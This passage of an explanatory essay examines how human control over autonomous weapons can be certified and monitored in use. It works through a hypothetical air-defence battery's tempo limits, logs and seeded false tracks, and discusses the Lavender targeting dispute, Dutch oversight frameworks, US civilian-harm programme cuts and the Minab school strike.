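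A News reported that the experts' two-year mandate also lets them recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Until at least 2028, then, limits on autonomous weapons will come mainly from existing law, national policy and the commanders who use the weapons.

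### When an envelope fails

An attacker could defeat the hypothetical battery's limit by launching three cheap drones together, because tracks that arrive close together overload the operator even when the average tempo is low.

An envelope is incomplete unless it states what the crew does when its limits are exceeded. If the battery goes on firing automatically, the limit gives no protection. If it waits for approval, an attacker can use decoys to suspend automatic fire just before the real missiles arrive. When three tracks appear together, the operator finishes checking the third 18 seconds later, which may be too late to save the base. An authority could certify a better fallback, such as a second operator who takes half the sky. If tracks divided evenly and randomly between the two operators, the battery could handle 5.6 a minute within the 5% limit. An attacker who sent everything through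 one half would reduce that to 2.8.

The crew may also fail to notice that it has left the envelope. Even when the long-run tempo is exactly 2.8 tracks a minute, random variation brings three or more tracks in about 53% of minutes, so an alarm based on one-minute counts would go off so often that the crew would soon ignore it. Counting over an hour removes most false alarms but delays real ones. If the tempo jumped from 2 to 8 tracks a minute, the hourly average would take eight minutes to pass 2.8, by which time 64 tracks would have appeared. With a ten-minute count, the delay would be about 80 seconds and 11 tracks, but at a steady average of 2 tracks a minute the count would still exceed the limit about 3% of the time.

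Software that counts the tracks waiting for the operator avoids this problem because it doesn't need an average. But it can't detect that she has slowed to 8 seconds a check unless it also times her, and no software on the battery tracks changes to airline routes. The operator would be best placed to notice these changes, but she is busiest when the limit matters.

Commanders will also want wider limits, often for good reasons. Suppose the commander of the invented battery, whose base has already taken a hit, asks for 4 tracks a minute instead of 2.8. The late share rises from 4.7% to 10.5%. Because more tracks also arrive, in an hour at the new limit the battery would fire on about 25 aircraft or missiles before the operator had finished checking them, compared with 8 at the old one. An authority considering such a request should look at that hourly number as well as the percentage, which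 may sound tolerable on its own.

Armed forces sometimes keep the limit and change the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that an earlier version of the Brimstone missile, which could only select targets by itself, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force then had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. A commander under missile attack would not have time to wait for such a modification.

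## Monitoring human control during use

A commander can keep to an operating envelope only if somebody notices when the crew has left it. The third answer to the doubts about certification is therefore to make the certificate provisional. An authority still certifies a configuration and its limits before fielding, but it then keeps collecting evidence about how crews use the weapon, and narrows or suspends the certificate if the evidence is unfavorable. Unlike a trial, this monitoring can show whether people exercise control in real attacks.

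### What to record and who acts on it

The invented battery's computer could log most of what a reviewer needs without any work by the operator. It could record when she began and finished each check, whether she vetoed, what her screen showed, and every switch between automatic fire and approval of each shot. Her reasons are harder to capture, because she has no time to write them down. She could press one of three keys with each veto (friendly, civilian, unidentified). After the shift, a reviewer could replay ten of her tracks, including some she let the battery fire on, and ask her to explain them.

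An operator's reasons matter because a correct decision may be luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a soldier who correctly identifies someone as a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, is helping that person. The charity also helps fighters, so the soldier's belief is true but poorly justified. An operator who vetoes an attack on an airliner only because it appeared in the south is lucky in the same way, but her veto would appear as a success in a log of outcomes.

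Somebody also has to decide beforehand which values call for action. The thresholds below are as invented as the battery.

| Record | Threshold | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per check | Average of the last 50 checks above 6.5 seconds | Lower the tempo limit | Software, at once |
| Vetoes | Weekly share doubles or halves | Replay a sample of tracks | Reviewer outside the battery |
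| Reasons | Operator cannot explain 3 of 10 decisions | Retrain and re-examine her | Battery commander |
| Mode changes | Any that nobody ordered | Approval before every shot until someone finds the cause | Battery commander |

The most contentious part is who should have the power to suspend automatic fire. The battery commander needs the weapon and so has a motive to explain away a bad number. A reviewer at a distant headquarters has no such motive, but isn't under missile attack. One compromise would give both the power to suspend, though the commander could override the reviewer for 24 hours by sending a written reason to the reviewer's superior. The reviewer should also see all the measures side by side. After the *Gettysburg* shoot-down, Vice Admiral Wikoff regretted that he had not added up problems he already knew about.

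### Updating the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Railways, nuclear plants and the British armed forces use them. For the hypothetical battery, the claim that at most 5% of checks are late at 2.8 tracks a minute rests on three assumptions: the veto window is 12 seconds, a check takes 6 seconds, and tracks arrive independently. Engineers can compare each assumption with the logs.

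Suppose that three months of logs show checks taking 6.5 seconds. A track can then wait only 5.5 seconds, and at 2.8 tracks a minute the late share rises from 4.7% to 9.9%. To get it back under 5%, the authority would have to lower the limit to about 1.78 tracks a minute. The extra half second of checking would cut the battery's permitted tempo by more than a third. Without the logs, the unit would have kept working to the old limit, which no longer held the late share under the certified 5%.

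A safety case updated in this way can also justify wider limits, for instance if a crew is faster than the one in the trials. But field data, like trial data, cover only the conditions the crew has faced, so three quiet months would not justify a higher tempo limit.

### Why approval rates mislead

The easiest number to take from a log is how often the operator lets the machine go ahead. Suppose she lets it fire on 99% of tracks. She may be a careful person with good software, or she may be rubber-stamping. Let q be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that she vetoes, and f the share of correct proposals that she vetoes by mistake. Then

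approval rate = 1 − [qc + (1 − q)f]

A reviewer who knows only the approval rate has one number for three unknowns, so very different crews can produce the same figure.

| Out of 1,000 proposals | Careful operator, good software | Inattentive operator, poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals she vetoes | 9 | 10 |
| Correct proposals she vetoes | 1 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
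| Wrong shots | 1 | 90 |

Timing each decision helps a little in monitoring control. Nobody can check a track in a tenth of a second, so approvals that fast are a bad sign. But an operator can watch a countdown for 12 seconds without taking anything in. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the ways people lose the awareness that control depends on, and timing decisions can't detect it.

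### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army has used to recommend people in Gaza as targets. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, then officers decide whether to accept the recommendation and others plan and carry out the strike, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But it raises the same question as the invented battery about how much a human check is worth when a machine supplies proposals quickly.

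In April 2024, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with intelligence sources. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. According to the full text, which a British campaign group reposted as JFJFP's *‘Lavender’*, the system marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that the magazine also reported an error rate of 10%.

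The army, by contrast, described the computer's output as advisory and said that people made the key decisions. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because both place a person between the list and the strike. It compares Lavender to a specialised search engine and asks what vetting follows the initial output. Both accounts could be accurate, since the army's reply describes a rule and the magazine's sources describe how they say people worked. This fits Hollnagel's distinction between work as imagined and work as done.

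If the reported figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it wrongly, and checking every name for 20 seconds would have taken 206 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. The content of a check matters more than its length. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the machine has marked a woman. The invented battery's operator needs only 6 seconds because her screen shows what distinguishes an airliner from a missile, but a quick look cannot establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

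In September 2024, Human Rights Watch assessed Lavender and three other Israeli tools and concluded that they appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding concerns the quality of the tools' proposals. The public evidence on how well people checked those proposals still consists mainly of conflicting accounts from unnamed officers and the army. A log of the times, reasons and refusals could settle much of the dispute for those allowed to read it.

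### Seeding false tracks

Airport security services measure their screeners' attention with false threats. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then displays a message saying that it was a test. Because the service knows which images contained a false threat, it can calculate how many each screener caught.

The hypothetical battery's software could do the same with false tracks. It would occasionally display a nonexistent airliner or returning jet and start the usual countdown. If the operator failed to veto the shot, the software would cancel the launch and record her failure.

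Ordinary logs do not record whether an operator would have acted differently had the target been different. Devitt draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. An operator who lets every countdown to firing run out is right about each real missile, but she would have treated an airliner the same way.

Suppose the operator normally catches 90% of the seeded tracks and a reviewer wants to know whether she has slipped to 70%. The number of seeded tracks required is

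n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 19.3

The value 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The square roots measure how much her results would vary by chance at each catch rate. The result, rounded up, is 20 seeded tracks. If 5% of all tracks are seeded, she has to handle about 400 tracks before the reviewer has those 20.

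This normal approximation is slightly optimistic for so small a sample. An exact calculation for 20 seeds sets the alarm at five misses, with a 4.3% chance of a false alarm and a 76% chance of detecting the fall. With 25 seeds and an alarm at six misses, the chance of detection rises to 81%. Smaller declines take much longer to detect, and a fall from 90% to 80% needs 69 seeds, or about 1,400 tracks.

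At 2.8 tracks a minute, 400 tracks take less than two and a half hours. At five an hour, they take 80 hours, or ten full shifts by the same operator. The reviewer can't speed this up by combining the results of several operators, because a good average could hide one who has stopped looking.

Harm can also occur before monitoring raises an alarm. If one real track in a hundred is a friendly or civilian aircraft, the 380 real tracks in the sample would include about four. An operator who catches only 70% of them would let the battery fire on 1.1 on average, compared with 0.4 at her old catch rate. So even a well-designed monitoring scheme may detect a decline only after an aircraft has been shot down. It can limit how long the problem lasts, which helps a good deal in a war of many months but very little in one that lasts a night.

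Seeding also has drawbacks in combat that it doesn't have at an airport, where a test delays a passenger by a few seconds. Each false track takes up 6 seconds of the operator's time. If the battery is already at its limit of 2.8 real tracks a minute and seeds make up 5% of all tracks, the total rises to 2.95 and the late share to 5.3%, so the authority would have to lower the limit for real tracks to about 2.7. A false track that leaked onto the network could lead a neighbouring battery to fire at nothing. A fault in the marker that cancels test launches could also cancel the shot at a real missile.

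Crews also change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. Some changes are useful, since people tend to miss rare things they are searching for, and seeding makes airliners on the screen less rare. But an operator may learn to recognise seeds by a quirk such as missing radio calls, and veto those while neglecting the rest. Designers can make this harder by building seeds from recordings of real flights. An operator who believes quick checks look careless may also prolong each one and so finish more of them late.

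A sensible compromise is to seed tracks during routine watches and stop as soon as an attack begins. This would keep operators in practice and show reviewers who had become inattentive during quiet periods. Reviewers would still have no measure of the catch rate during an attack, when it matters most, and would have to judge it afterwards from recordings.

### Falling back automatically

Reviewers take days to act, so some responses have to be automatic. The invented battery's software could switch it from automatic fire to approval before every shot whenever a monitored value crossed its limit. One simple trigger would be two missed seeds in a row. If the operator misses a share m of the seeds, the switch happens after an average of (1 + m)/m² seeds.

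| Catch rate | Seeds before two misses in a row, on average | Tracks, at 5% seeding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 2,200 |
| 70% | 14 | 290 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 47 |

The trigger rarely interrupts a good operator and responds quickly when an operator stops paying attention. It is least useful for moderate declines, for which the 20-seed test gives firmer evidence.

Choosing a safe state to fall back to is harder. Devitt imagines an armed drone that normally combines its own image recognition with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. If it lost communications, its remaining evidence might not justify an attack, and it might have to withdraw. Withdrawing would mean abandoning the mission, but a battery that stops firing leaves the people at its base undefended, so stopping is not a safe state for them.

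Requiring approval before every shot makes little difference while the operator is working normally within the tempo limit, because she finishes most checks in time anyway. But the seeds trigger the fallback when she has stopped paying attention, and then there may be nobody approving shots. The switch therefore has to call in a second person. It also has to be impossible to overlook, given that the crew of the *John S. McCain* lost track of which station was steering the ship. The commander needs a way to restore automatic fire during an attack, and the log has to record who did so and why. If there are ten overrides in a week, either the threshold is wrong or the crew needs help.

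### Oversight before, during and after deployment

Logs and triggers inside a unit do not determine who monitors the unit. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, addresses this with a framework that Verdiesen developed with colleagues, including Santoni de Sio. The framework divides control into three layers (technology, people working with technology, and governance) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). Verdiesen and her colleagues then sorted the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use into the nine resulting categories.

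| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| People and technology | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can direct the release of weapons | Report after each use of a weapon |
| Technology | Setting that determines how freely the weapon may fire | Guidance, in weapons that have it | Assessment of the damage |

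Some of these instruments are stronger than those elsewhere. The military police pass each report on the use of a weapon to the public prosecutor, so someone outside the chain of command sees it. But when the researchers applied the framework to an autonomous weapon, two of the middle boxes no longer worked. In the governance layer, the military runs the targeting process itself, and no independent body observes it during an operation. In the layer below, the weapon chooses its own actions within its goals, so no person directs each one.

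Monitoring in use could partly fill both gaps. The invented battery's logs and seeds show whether a person still intervenes in individual engagements, though they can't restore control over a weapon with no operator. The reviewer outside the battery could serve as the independent observer if the ministry placed that person outside the operational command. Armed forces would object that an outsider who can suspend a weapon during a battle endangers the crew. That is a fair objection to giving outsiders an immediate veto, but it doesn't apply to letting them read the log.

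Verdiesen and her colleagues also noticed that units can change their rules of engagement in response to their own reports, but the findings of a national evaluation rarely reach the next mission mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate and a single country conducts the evaluation. A weapon's operators and its certifying authority may likewise belong to different organisations. If nobody has to send the operators' logs to the authority, the certificate stays as it was when issued.

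### Duties to report and investigate

International law already requires some of this feedback. Under Additional Protocol I, states must require commanders to prevent and suppress breaches and to report them to the competent authorities. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have added that states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents with autonomous weapons that may involve violations of IHL, and to take appropriate action. The draft used the weaker "should" for measures against automation bias.

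These duties begin only with a possible breach of the law, which is too late for monitoring control. Suppose the hypothetical battery's operator vetoes a shot at an airliner one second before launch. Nobody has broken the law, so nobody has to report the event, though engineers would learn more from it than from many ordinary checks. Civil aviation collects reports of near misses, often confidentially, so that pilots can admit mistakes without being punished. The Dutch arrangement shows a conflict that a military version would face. If prosecutors see every report, crews have good reason to write as little as possible, but if prosecutors don't, serious wrongdoing could be recorded only as a lesson learned. Separate channels would help, with a confidential one for near misses and a formal one for harm.

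### Investigating civilian harm in the United States

The United States had begun to build a system of this kind for harm to civilians. In 2022, after several botched air strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan for standard data collection, specialist posts in the commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to gather lessons. Congress then wrote the centre into law. The centre's staff fell from 40 to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Officials told CBS News that the wider programme had lost roughly 90% of its staff since March 2025.

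Hegseth has long complained that restrictive rules hamper those who fight, but his commanders supported the civilian protection programme. Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, cite a ProPublica report that every commander polled opposed cuts and said the experts helped them do their jobs. By late August 2026, a proposal to restore the programme to about 70 posts, from more than 150 originally, was awaiting Hegseth's signature.

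The Pentagon's inspector general also found that the Army had stopped funding the programme's data platform. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the department had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* adds that service members now assess where civilians are with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also supports targeting. If the same outdated record is used to select a target and then to assess the civilians around it, the assessment will repeat the error, even though software may well read more reports than nine people can.

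Even a working system often can't establish the truth about a target. The Pentagon told Congress that American forces had killed 153 civilians in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 258 in the same campaign. The Pentagon had relied on intelligence, images and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone, and was still assessing 15 other incidents. An air-defence crew may learn from wreckage what it shot down, but if the operator vetoes a track that then flies away, she may never learn whether she was right. Seeded tracks avoid this uncertainty only because the people who invented them already know the right answer.

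On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some American analysts had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

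Planners were using Maven to process intelligence and help with targeting. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that published reports do not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. Even if both statements are true, the human check may not have been worth much, because an officer could have spent an hour on the file and given good reasons for approving it while relying on an outdated description of the site. A log of decision times would not have revealed that problem, but a duty to connect the analysts' remarks to the targeting database might have, and it would have taken little effort.

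Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the Iran school strike, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon described it as ongoing. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and that it may have been a war crime. The Pentagon still had not released its conclusions as of 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

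Until they see the report, other commands can't use it to correct their own databases, and an authority that certifies targeting software can't use it to update a safety case. The defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days don't begin while the department calls the investigation ongoing.
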